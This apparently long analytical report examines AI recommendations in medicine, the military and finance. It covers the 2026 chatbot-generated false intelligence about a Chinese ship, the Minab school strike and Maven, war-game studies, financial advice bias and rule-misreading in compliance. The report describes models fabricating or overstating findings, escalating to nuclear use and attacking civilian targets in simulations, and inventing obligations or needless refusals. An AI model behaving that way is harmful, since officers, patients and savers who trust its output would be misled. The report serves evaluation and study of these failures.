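An unneeded blood test causes harm mainly through what doctors do when a result looks abnormal. Laboratories commonly set the normal range of a test so that 95% of healthy people fall within it. The standard American blood chemistry panel, one of the most common additions in the NEJM AI study, has 14 measurements. If they varied independently, a healthy person would have a 51% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁴) of at least one abnormal result. The real chance is lower because some of the measurements rise and fall together, but false alarms are still common.

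A positive test result is more likely to be false when the disease is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. The test will give 9 correct positives and 99 false ones, so only 8% of the positive results will be correct. If 200 of the 1,000 patients had the disease, the same test would give 180 correct positives and 80 false ones, so 69% would be correct. A doctor who has examined the patient can often tell which situation applies. A model given only a short note may lack the information to distinguish them, and may then recommend the test in both.

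The care that follows an unneeded test can be riskier than the test. Dean Ariel, one of the researchers on the Choosing Wisely study, told Swan that an unnecessary MRI scan often finds a bulging disc that causes no symptoms, "setting off unnecessary worry and treatment". An ultrasound of a harmless thyroid lump can lead to a needle biopsy and then to surgery on a growth that would never have made the patient ill. A patient who loses the whole thyroid has to take hormone tablets for life.

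An unneeded drug can cause side effects and gives the patient no benefit. The models in the NEJM AI study recommended nearly twice as many new drugs as the physicians, but the published accounts do not include the number that had no medical reason. In the mental-health audit, models suggested benzodiazepines, sedatives that can cause dependence, in 19–30% of relevant answers about generalised anxiety. Nearly all of those answers included a warning, a time limit or a statement that other drugs should come first.

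Missed care usually does harm more directly than unneeded care. For example, a cancer grows if nobody orders the test that would reveal it. Missed care is probably the more harmful mistake when a patient's own doctor is unsure what to do, since recommending nothing in the NOHARM cases often risked severe harm. At ordinary visits, where doctors in the NEJM AI study usually saw no need for any test, unneeded care may well do more harm in total because it affects many more people. These judgements are tentative because NOHARM measured potential harm, the NEJM AI study measured cost, and no patient received the care in either.

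### A trial that could settle the question

A decisive trial would have to count the harm from both unneeded care and missed care in real patients. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Jason Abaluck, Anja Sautmann and three colleagues tested part of such a design at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a plan for each patient, read a model's feedback and could then revise the plan. They changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. Physicians compared the original and final plans without knowing which was which, and laboratory tests checked for common conditions. The physicians had also examined and treated the same patients, so they could use information that a written note would leave out. But because each patient received the physician's care, the study could compare only the quality of the plans, not their effects on patients.

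A trial to measure the consequences of model recommendations could randomly assign clinicians to three groups. The first would work without a model, the second would see everything the model recommended, and the third would see only the recommendations that the software could tie to a finding in the patient's record and to a guideline or study. If the second group missed less needed care than the first but did a greater number of harmful procedures, the third group's results would show whether requiring evidence can prevent the extra procedures without causing clinicians to miss care again. Randomising clinicians would be better than randomising individual visits, because clinicians can apply what they learn from a model to other patients, as those at Penda Health may have done.

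The researchers would need to follow patients for about a year, rather than the 14 days of Penda's second trial, because a test, a biopsy and an operation can be months apart. They would count late diagnoses, emergency admissions, deaths, complications of procedures and reactions to drugs. Before the trial began, patients and doctors would have to agree on how much worse one harm is than another. Otherwise, if the trial found fewer missed cancers but more needless biopsies, people could still disagree about whether patients were better off overall.

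The size of the trial depends on which patients take part. If 10% of patients suffered serious harm without the model and 7% with it, a trial would need about 1,350 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 1% and 0.7%, it would need about 14,700 in each group. A trial that randomised clinicians would need more patients in both cases. Starting with patients whose doctors are already seeking a specialist's advice would be cheaper, but a good result there would not justify using the same model at routine visits. Routine visits would need the larger trial, and they are also where the models in the NEJM AI study added most of their tests.

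## Military recommendations and courses of action

A commander usually has less evidence than a doctor about whether an adviser is any good. Researchers can compare patients treated with and without a model's advice, but they can't repeat a war to make the same comparison. A commander may also have only minutes to ask for reasons. Armed forces use language models anyway. According to OODA Loop's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*, US Marines sailing through the Pacific used one to sort foreign intelligence and alert their superiors to possible threats.

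### From an assessment to an order

In a military headquarters, analysts read reports, photographs and intercepted messages, and write an assessment of what an enemy has or is doing. Planners use the assessment to draft courses of action. The commander chooses one, changes one or rejects them all, and units receive an order. Most people work from what the previous group wrote and never see the raw material. A large force could not function otherwise, but if the analyst leaves out a doubt, the planners and the commander may never learn of it.

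An assessment describes a situation, but it can determine what people do. If officers at a wartime headquarters read that a ship is carrying parts for nuclear weapons, they will start planning to stop it, even if no one has recommended that.

Secrecy makes the evidence for military recommendations hard to check. A doctor who doubts a summary can open the patient's record, but an officer leading a boarding party may not have clearance to read the intercept behind the order, even if the order links to it.

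Time pressure is another obstacle to checking a recommendation. A ship can leave the area and a missile launcher can drive away, so a commander who spends an hour checking may lose the chance to act. People who want more checks in targeting have to accept that some of them will let a real threat escape.

Enemies also try to deceive, using decoys, false messages and stories planted for foreign analysts to find. Defense One (2026) reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, said AI now allows missions that would have been impossible years ago, and warned that hostile groups with simple AI tools are eroding confidence in digital information. If an enemy plants the same false claim on ten websites and a model cites all ten, the answer will look well supported. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), a study from the British security research centre CETaS, notes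 that questions about the validity of sources apply to AI as much as to older kinds of intelligence.

A commander can rarely test a plan before using it. After a strike on a building, investigators may find out what was inside, but not what the enemy would have done if the commander had waited a day.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship. CNN revealed on 18 September that the report was wrong and that an analyst had produced it with a chatbot (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

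Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) relates CNN's account of how the report came about. The analyst worked for Special Operations Command and had information about the ship's manifest, or cargo list, from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii. The analyst entered this information into a chatbot, which combined open-source material with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard intelligence report format, and sent it out.

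Shortly before the planned operation, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered how the analyst had written it, and called off the operation. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

All of this depends on people whom CNN did not name, and some parts have more support than others. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces the passages in which CNN attributes each claim:

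| Claim | Who told CNN |
|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of the four |
| Military aircraft were in the air | One of those two, and another source |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |

The Pentagon and the Pacific headquarters did not answer CNN's questions. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Four sources give reasonably good support to the central claim that the military prepared an operation because of a false report. The statement that this nearly started a war is one person's prediction of how China would have reacted, and a boarding might also have ended in a diplomatic protest.

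CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, so it is hard to say what kind of mistake the chatbot made. The Maritime Executive calls it a hallucination and writes that the chatbot made up its conclusion. That may be right, but the chatbot could also have exaggerated something in the manifest. Many industrial goods, such as vacuum pumps and high-strength metals, have both civilian and nuclear uses. If the manifest listed such pumps, the chatbot could have correctly said that they "could be used in a nuclear programme", but calling them "components of a nuclear weapons programme" would have been an overstatement. The distinction matters for prevention because anyone who compared the report with the manifest could catch an invented item, but it might take an engineer to notice that an ordinary pump had been described as a nuclear component.

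It is also unclear whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government one, though this may not matter much. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial products. TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* says that a government chatbot would probably be a copy of a commercial one with government intelligence added.

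None of these accounts includes a recommendation from the chatbot to board the ship. The chatbot supplied a false finding, and people decided to act on it. A rule that limited models to summaries would therefore have allowed the finding, if identifying a cargo counts as describing it. A rule that required evidence only for recommendations would also have allowed it.

The decision to prepare a boarding also had weaknesses. If boarding an innocent Chinese ship is three times as bad as letting nuclear components through, then by the formula for the decision threshold, officials should board only if the probability that the ship carries the components is above 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. An unconfirmed reading of a manifest would hardly justify that much confidence. Nuclear components are also a very rare cargo. If one ship in 1,000 carried them, a chatbot that recognised that ship but wrongly flagged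 1% of the others would flag about ten innocent ships for each guilty one. The analyst may have had a good reason to suspect this ship, which would improve the odds. Even so, officials should check a startling answer from one query against a second source before aircraft take off.

The second use of AI added no evidence but probably made the finding more persuasive. Schuler (2026) notes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Officers trust that format because an analyst used to have to do some work to fill it in, but a chatbot can fill it in without that work. If the false report had gone into a classified database, another analyst's chatbot could later have retrieved it and treated it as independent confirmation.

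The military caught the error, which is some evidence for human review, but only after commanders had committed people and aircraft. One success also doesn't show how often such checks work, because mistakes that nobody catches aren't reported as near misses. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that the services have no common procedure for finding them. According to TechSpot, analysts are also under growing pressure to issue reports faster with AI, which leaves them less time to compare an answer with its source.

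### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the same war, two cruise missiles hit the Shajaret Tayebe Primary School in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, 123 of them children, and attributed the attack to the United States. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes these findings and mentions a separate UN communication that counted at least 168 deaths.

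Many people blamed AI, partly because the American military had used it so heavily. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The Wall Street Journal reported that American forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days. "Suggested" could refer to very different tasks, such as finding a new target in a photograph or sorting a list of targets that analysts had approved years before.

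The best-documented failure at Minab was an uncorrected database entry, and it involved no language model. The United States had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility, and it later became a school. The Los Angeles Times found that an American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. That tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry, and The New York Times reported that the images they used were seven years old.

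The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement is years late. At least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to it. American doctrine also includes an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it carried out this step.

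Bloomberg's later investigation, which EconoTimes summarises, describes a more direct role for software in the decision. People involved in the military's internal review told Bloomberg that the records still described the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven then listed it among the sites it recommended attacking on the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The software had cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts.

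If Bloomberg's sources are right, a machine recommended attacking a school, but the recommendation may not have caused the attack. Officers choosing targets by hand from the same database would have found the same wrong entry and might have made the same choice. But they would have worked more slowly and selected fewer sites, and one of them might have asked for a recent photograph. The published accounts do not contain enough evidence to show which outcome is more likely, or whether Claude or another part of Maven produced the recommendation.

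Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. The software could still have played a large role, since a person can approve a list without examining it. The Pentagon had not published its investigation by 23 October 2026. According to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility for the strike either.

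The Minab case shows a weakness in the proposal to require a source for every recommendation. As Bloomberg describes it, Maven's recommendation accurately reflected its source, the official record of the building, and a link to that record would have made the recommendation look sound. A useful citation would also have included the age of the photographs and the date someone last confirmed what the building was.

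Even a good citation is less useful when officers have little time to check it. If an officer needs one hour to check a target against recent images and other databases, 100 officers would need ten hours to check 1,000 targets. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's original Maven project, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work. He also said there was no excuse for failing to verify intelligence. A command with too few people to check 1,000 targets can still meet that standard by attacking fewer.

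Central Command has since tightened its procedures and begun using AI more widely to verify intelligence, which is a sensible use of the technology. Some targeting experts want software to compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and refer any conflict to a person. If the program reports that "the database lists a naval facility and the map shows a school", an officer can check that description in a minute. The program could also find the 2019 note, but only if someone connected the databases first.

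### Ten plans in eight seconds

Software can draft military courses of action. The US Air Force has tested this in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In these experiments, battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, work on simulated problems with and without AI tools.

The task in DASH-2, in 2025, was to match available aircraft and weapons to targets. A general involved in the project said that software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. The general added that not all of the software's plans were workable and that people would still have to check them. For the later DASH-3, the Air Force reported that 97% of the plans from the best tool were viable, compared with 48% of those from human planners.

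Companies and an Air Force team built the tools for these experiments with help from battle managers. The Air Force described the tools as "microservices", small programs that each handle one step of the job. They were not general chatbots like the one in the ship case, and a program that can choose only from a list of real aircraft with known ranges and weapons cannot invent a squadron. The results are therefore weak evidence about what a language model would propose if an officer asked it for a plan.

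The Air Force ran the experiments, decided what counted as viable and announced the scores. It has an interest in the programme's success, though it also volunteered the unflattering result from DASH-2. The DASH-3 comparison also favours the software because it sets the best of several tools against human planners in general, and the best performer in any group will look better than the average partly through luck. A fairer test would compare the best tool with the best human team, or choose the tool in one experiment and score it in the next.

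A commander also needs only one good plan. If each human plan has a 48% chance of being viable, and the chances are independent, at least one of three will be viable 86% of the time (1 − 0.52³). Ten machine plans, each with a 97% chance, will almost certainly include a viable one, but there is also a 26% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰) that at least one is unworkable and has to be found. If an officer takes five minutes to check a plan, ten plans take 50 minutes, compared with 15 minutes for three. The extra 35 minutes would more than cancel the nearly 16 minutes saved in drafting, unless the officer checks only the most promising plans or the software can show quickly why each one works.

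The 97% is still impressive. Even if the winner was lucky and the judges were sympathetic, the gap of 49 percentage points is probably real. Tired planners under time pressure make mistakes with fuel, range and timing that a computer can avoid.

However, the score leaves out much of what a commander has to decide. Under American doctrine, planners check whether a course of action is feasible with the time and resources available, adequate to achieve the mission, and acceptable, meaning lawful and worth the losses and risk. A judgement that a plan is tactically viable mostly addresses feasibility. It doesn't establish that the plan is the best one available, that the harm to civilians would be proportionate or that the enemy would respond as the simulation assumed.

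A viability score also does not test whether the facts of the scenario are correct. The plan to board the Chinese ship may have been viable, with aircraft in range and a trained team ready. A planning tool that scored its viability would not have exposed the mistake, which was in the intelligence.

### Language models in war games

War games come closer to testing whether a model's choices are acceptable. A researcher describes a crisis, gives a model the role of a government or its adviser, and records what it chooses. The games are cheap and nobody gets hurt, but the results need careful interpretation because the choices have no real consequences.

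In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Across 21 games, they could choose actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. No model chose to give way, though some reduced the violence. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply.

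GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. This is worrying for military use because real crises often involve deadlines. An army that tested a model in exercises without deadlines could underestimate how aggressive the model's advice would be in an emergency.

The study's 21 games between three models are a small sample, and the setting encouraged confrontation. The models also played leaders rather than advisers, and a model that plays to win may be more cautious when an officer asks it for options and their risks. No people played the same games, so we can't tell how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the rules. The models are also at least a generation old. The study is good evidence that a model can treat nuclear weapons as just another option, but we can infer little from it about how often a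 current model would recommend them to a real headquarters.

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds, Atalan and colleagues, 2025) tested advice more directly by asking seven models to choose responses to 400 scenarios written with the help of experts. Qwen2 72B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose markedly more escalatory responses than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Models also often recommended less escalation and less intervention for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain.

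Some of this difference may be defensible, since countries have different alliances, forces and interests. But an officer who asks for advice on a crisis would not know that the model's starting point depends on the country. Like the medical models that recommended hospital care for different proportions of patients, these models apply thresholds for action that nobody chose.

In a Chinese experiment, by contrast, the simulated use of weapons fell to zero with an AI system. Marine Insight's *Chinese AI system cuts simulated coastguard weapons use risk* describes a computer war game in which a coastguard vessel protected fishing boats from four to six foreign vessels. The system judged whether an approaching vessel was passing through, fishing or trying to harass the coastguard, and was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 68.5% for an older rule-based system. The researchers said that AI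 could help commanders use less force, for example by using water cannon instead of lethal weapons.

A professor at the China Coast Guard Academy led that study, and the published description does not identify the system as a language model. It still shows that machine advice need not push towards violence. The mechanism is plausible, because a commander who knows that a vessel is only fishing has no reason to fire on it. However, an error rate of about one in ten would be alarming if the system's reading were the only basis for using force. Real crews also disguise their intentions, and they would learn what behaviour the system classifies as harmless.

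Concern about escalation began with earlier models. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues (2024) had models control eight imaginary nations. All five models tested showed some tendency to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they launched nuclear weapons. One of the worst performers was a version of GPT-4 that no sensible headquarters would use, because it had not yet been trained to follow instructions safely.

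*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compares language models with human experts, which most such studies do not do. Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play out a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and ran the same game with models. The models' choices were similar to the experts' overall, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them significantly. The similarity makes "an AI would start a war" too simple a conclusion, but average agreement would be little comfort in a particular crisis where models and experts differed.

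The same model can also give different advice on the same facts. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) tested five models that answered in their own words instead of choosing from a list. All five gave answers that differed in substance from one attempt to the next. Rewording the question without changing its meaning could alter the advice more than the models' built-in randomness did. If two staff officers describe the same crisis in slightly different words and receive different plans, the evidence cannot explain the difference. As a rough check, an officer could ask several times and distrust any recommendation that changes.

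### Measuring legal risk

A recommendation can be unacceptable even if it does not escalate a conflict. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilian ones and forbids deliberate attacks on the latter. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) introduces a benchmark that measures how often models break this rule. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 took part in 90 simulated conflicts set in three regions. The benchmark counted how often each model chose civilian targets and "dual-use" ones, such as a power station that supplies both a base and a city, and added up the civilian casualties attached to each choice.

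All three models attacked civilian objects. LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 such attacks per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. The models also accepted more harm over time, with the average casualty value of their strikes rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

A count like this measures legal risk, not guilt. Whether a real attack is lawful depends on what the commander knew, how the enemy was using the building and what precautions were possible. A simulation settles most of this in advance with a label. In one respect the label makes the models' results look worse, because they were given it and still chose targets marked as civilian. At Minab, by contrast, the record marked a school as military, and a model with a perfect score on Drinkall's benchmark could have recommended striking it.

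The three models are ordinary commercial or public versions, without the instructions and filters that a military supplier would presumably add. Those additions might prevent most of the civilian strikes, and a developer could test this with the same benchmark. The large gap between LLaMA 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 is probably the most useful result. An army that switches models to save money or gain speed may also change how much civilian harm its staff's first drafts allow, and it should measure that change before the drafts reach a commander.

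## Financial advice and regulatory compliance

Financial advice is easier to test than military advice. Researchers can describe the same client to a model many times, change one fact and see whether the recommendation changes. Years later, anyone can look up what a different portfolio would have earned, although that doesn't show which choice was sensible beforehand. Compliance questions, such as whether a bank must report a payment, often have an answer in a written rule, so a model can give a clearly wrong answer.

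### Adding "move 20% into bonds" to a summary

Suppose a saver asks a model to summarise an investment statement that lists £90,000 in a global share fund and £10,000 in cash. The model describes both correctly and adds, "To reduce risk, move 20% into bonds." Bonds are loans to governments or companies, and their prices usually move less than share prices.

This could mean moving £20,000 out of shares. If shares then fell by 40% while bonds and cash held their value, the saver would have £72,000 instead of £64,000. The statement could belong to someone who needs £70,000 for a house in two years, to whom that difference would matter a great deal. But if it belongs to a 35-year-old with a secure job who won't touch the money for 30 years, the move could be expensive. If shares returned 6% a year and bonds 3%, the £20,000 would grow to about £115,000 in shares but only £49,000 in bonds.

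To support its advice, the model would need to know:

- what the money is for, and when the saver will need it
- the saver's income, debts, emergency savings and other investments, since a pension may already hold plenty of bonds
- how large a loss the saver could afford, and how large a loss they are willing to risk
- which bonds it is recommending, and what they cost to hold
- the fees and tax on selling the shares.

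The type of bond matters because some bond funds are risky too. Duration measures a fund's sensitivity to interest rates, and a fund with a duration of eight years loses about 8% of its value when rates rise by one percentage point.

A saver may also be willing to risk money they can't afford to lose, such as a house deposit. Financial regulators generally expect advisers to find out both how much risk a client is willing to take and how much they can afford to lose before recommending anything. Without these facts, a model could still usefully point out that a 40% fall in shares would cost this saver £36,000, since that figure can be calculated from the statement alone.

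### The weight of one answer

Even when models have a client's details, they may make little use of most of them. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, invented 1,000 clients and asked GPT-4o and three GPT-5.4 models to build each one a portfolio from 20 products. They then worked out which details best predicted the advice. In most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance had 57–88% of the predictive weight, and income had little. The full-sized GPT-5.4 drew on a wider range of details. Ross and Lo object to advice that hardly changes when a client's income or deadline changes. They do not claim to know the right portfolio for anyone, and risk tolerance may well deserve the most weight.

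This reliance is a problem because people do not answer the risk question consistently. In an American survey, 41% of households gave a different answer two years later. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, described 800 of these households to seven current models, once with their 2007 answer and once with their 2009 answer, keeping everything else the same. Across all 800 households, the recommended share of stocks shifted by an average of about 10 percentage points with the steadiest model and 16 with the least steady. Among households that had changed their answer, it shifted by 24 to 35 points. Repeating an identical prompt changed the recommended share by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so randomness explains little of these shifts.

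The 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews, so some people may really have changed their minds. But the models' advice varied about as much with answers from a different group of people, collected six months apart with no crisis in between. The advice changed most for households under 40, by an average of 20 points, compared with 10 points for those aged 60 and over.

Human advisers also respond to stated risk tolerance, though apparently less than a language model does. Bakshi and colleagues cite a comparison by Rumpf and others in which a model's advice was about three times as sensitive to stated risk tolerance as human advisers' advice.

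Warning the models that the answer was unreliable made most of them steadier, but clients who had refused to take any risk were now advised to hold 22% in stocks instead of 4%. A clarifying question worked much better. In a scripted test, when clients explained that they had picked the wrong answer by mistake, the change in advice caused by that answer fell from 33.5 points to 1.9. The models still adjusted their advice when a client confirmed a real change of mind. Real clients may be less clear than the script, and because the researchers supplied the question, the test does not show that a model would ask it unprompted.

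### Gender, caste and favourite shares

Advice can also change with facts that should matter little. For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues had 1,000 American adults write requests for advice, then gave the requests to GPT-5.2. The model recommended a higher share of stocks to men than to women. The researchers then added labels such as "I am a man" at random to requests that did not reveal the writer's gender. About two-thirds of the gap came from differences in what men and women wrote, and one-third from the label alone. Labels for race made almost no difference.

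An audit in India, *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026), found that a model's advice left clients from historically disadvantaged castes and tribes with substantially less money than other clients. It also found a gap between men and women, which shrank sharply when the profiles included the client's district. An adviser might have reasons to treat groups differently, such as women's longer average lifespans, but a group label doesn't show a particular client's income or plans.

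Language models also favour certain investments. In *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025), Qwen-Plus, a model from Alibaba, put 31.57% of the money in its stock recommendations into Apple. Apple made up roughly 5% of world share indexes at the time, so a client would need a good reason to hold six times as much. *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025) found that models leaned towards large companies, which could lead them to overlook good smaller ones. *Biased echoes* (Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann) compared portfolios from early versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini with a global share fund. The chatbots' portfolios were riskier on all five measures, including fees and concentration in American shares. All these models are now old, so the studies are better evidence that such preferences exist than of which shares today's models favour.

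A model may have a default risk profile. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) found that GPT's was moderately aggressive when researchers gave it no client to imagine, while Llama's was more cautious. The saver who asked only for a summary might therefore get "move 20% into bonds" from one model and no such advice from another.

### Gains and losses from following the advice

Poorly tailored advice may still be better than what people do on their own. Choukhmane and colleagues simulated the lives of people who followed GPT-5.2's advice every year. Nearly all of them had savings of more than $10,000 by the age of 30 and owned diversified share funds, whereas many of the real respondents had saved little. The advice was weaker after a job loss, when the simulated people cut their spending sharply even if they had enough savings to avoid it. *Using Large Language Models for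 Financial Advice*, by Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues, tested 32 models on 64 investor profiles and found the advice generally suitable.

Too much caution also costs clients money. *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (King's Business School, 2026) describes a study in which 190 professional advisers and nine models chose portfolios for the same ten fictional wealthy clients. Most of the models chose safer portfolios than the advisers did. With the most cautious model, £100,000 would grow to an estimated £189,100 over 20 years, compared with £230,700 under the average adviser. But a typical adviser's fee of 1% a year would reduce the second figure to £190,300, about what the client would have after following the model for free. The advisers are also an imperfect standard, because they tended to project their own investment preferences onto clients.

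Some bad advice is easier to identify because it breaks a rule. In September 2025 the British consumer group Which? put 40 questions about money, law, health and travel to six AI tools, and published the results that November. Its experts gave the tools overall scores from 55% (Meta AI) to 71% (Perplexity). One question contained a deliberate mistake: "How should I invest my £25k annual ISA allowance?" An ISA is a tax-free savings account, and the allowance was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax rules. Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it.

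The lowest-scoring tool caught an error that ChatGPT, the most popular one, missed, so a single question is a poor guide to which tool to trust. Perplexity, the top scorer, and ChatGPT both linked to expensive tax-refund companies alongside the free government service. Companies have since replaced the models that Which? tested, but it is still useful to test whether a model accepts a false premise, because any advice based on that premise is unsupported.

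None of these studies measured what real savers lost. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) provides the closest evidence. Participants chose between two funds that tracked the same index, one of which was certain to leave them with more money after fees. The share of correct choices rose by 23.6 percentage points when the researchers told a chatbot to promote the better fund, and fell by 29.3 points when they told it to promote the worse one. Disclosing that a bank stood to gain from the choice made no significant difference.

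Financial knowledge gave limited protection against misleading advice. The University of Bayreuth (2026) reports that among participants who invested larger amounts, a group with generally higher financial literacy, more than 87% chose correctly without advice, but fewer than half did after misleading advice. The experiment is strong evidence that people will follow bad recommendations from a chatbot, but it does not show how often ordinary chatbots make them, because the researchers instructed this one to make them. Losses in real accounts would also be hard to interpret, because a sound portfolio can lose money in a bad year.

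### Four ways to misread a rulebook

In compliance, a model can turn a correct description of one rule into a wrong instruction. In a hypothetical rulebook, rule 12 requires banks to report cash deposits above £10,000, and rule 47, many pages later, exempts registered charities. The limit was £5,000 until last year. A separate guidance note suggests that banks "may wish to ask" where the cash came from. The table shows four mistakes a model could make.

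| Mistake | The model's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing a duty | "A director must approve each report." | Needless delay |
| Missing an exception | "Report the charity's deposit of £12,000." | Needless report |
| Applying a repealed rule | "Report the deposit of £6,000." | Needless report |
| Turning guidance into an obligation | "Refuse the deposit unless the customer proves where the cash came from." | Needless refusal |

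The same mistakes can cause a breach. If the old limit had been £20,000, a model that applied it would let the bank accept a £15,000 deposit without reporting it.

A citation may not reveal the missed exception. Rule 12 exists, so a link to it would make the advice about the charity look correct. *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that the conditions for an obligation routinely appear elsewhere in the rules. Software that retrieves only the passage most similar to the question can therefore miss them.

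Tests of these systems may overlook some needless refusals. *RIRAG* (2024) introduced a set of questions based on 40 documents, about 640,000 words, from Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial centre with its own rules. The questions come only from passages that contain obligations. This is a sensible way to test whether a model can find a duty, but a model that finds duties everywhere might also do well. To catch that fault, a test would need plenty of questions where the right answer is that the firm is free to choose. It would also need to include superseded rules to test whether a model can tell which version applies.

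A more recent project, *FinRegQA-EU* (2026), covers questions about European financial rules. Its prompt tells the model to answer the specific question rather than a more general one, and to prefer a partial answer with "honest gaps" to a complete one. For the charity, a good partial answer would give the rule and add that the model had not checked for exemptions, so the compliance officer would know what to look up.

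### Reports of suspicious activity

Banks must tell the authorities when they suspect money laundering, and an employee usually writes a report explaining what looks suspicious. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) describes this work as slow and inconsistent, which can delay filing. Software can draft the explanation in seconds, but the draft may make the case seem stronger than the evidence justifies.

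*KONTOGRAPH* (2026) describes a monitoring system that wrote, "The alert rests on 0 related payment(s)", because it had flagged a general indicator but used a template meant for particular payments. A language model did not write this sentence, but the system's developers consider the fault characteristic of automated reports. Their corrected version states that the indicator alone does not identify conduct to report.

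*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) includes explanations that a language model wrote about suspected money mules, people who pass criminals' money through their own accounts. In one, the model wrote that a recently opened account "could indicate a sudden increase in account activity", but an account's opening date is not evidence of increased activity. An analyst still confirmed the customer as a suspected mule, so the alert was useful even though this reason for it was poor.

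The model's explanation of another case was better. It included two facts an analyst could check, that the customer had received money from 97 people in 180 days and had sent money to nine countries. But it also described the case as "very high risk (99.44 percentile)", which a hurried reader could mistake for near certainty, although the figure is only a ranking. If a bank had a million customers, 500 of them mules, about 5,600 customers would rank at least that high. Even if those 5,600 included all 500 mules, only about one in eleven would be a mule. Analysts confirmed both of these published cases, so they do not show what the model writes about innocent customers.

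One proposed safeguard is a second AI system that checks each draft. In *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), these checks include comparing the draft with previously approved reports. This may improve consistency, but a draft can resemble an approved report and still describe payments that never took place.

Failing to report a suspicious transaction can let a criminal move money and put the bank in breach of the law. An unnecessary report can contribute to a decision to close an innocent customer's account, which may leave them unable to receive wages or pay rent. The bank pays the fine for a breach, while the customer suffers most of the harm from a wrongful closure, so compliance staff have an incentive to accept poorly supported recommendations to report. Many countries also forbid banks to tell customers about these reports, which makes mistakes hard to discover. There is little public evidence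 of how many closures began with a model's recommendation.

### The Deloitte report

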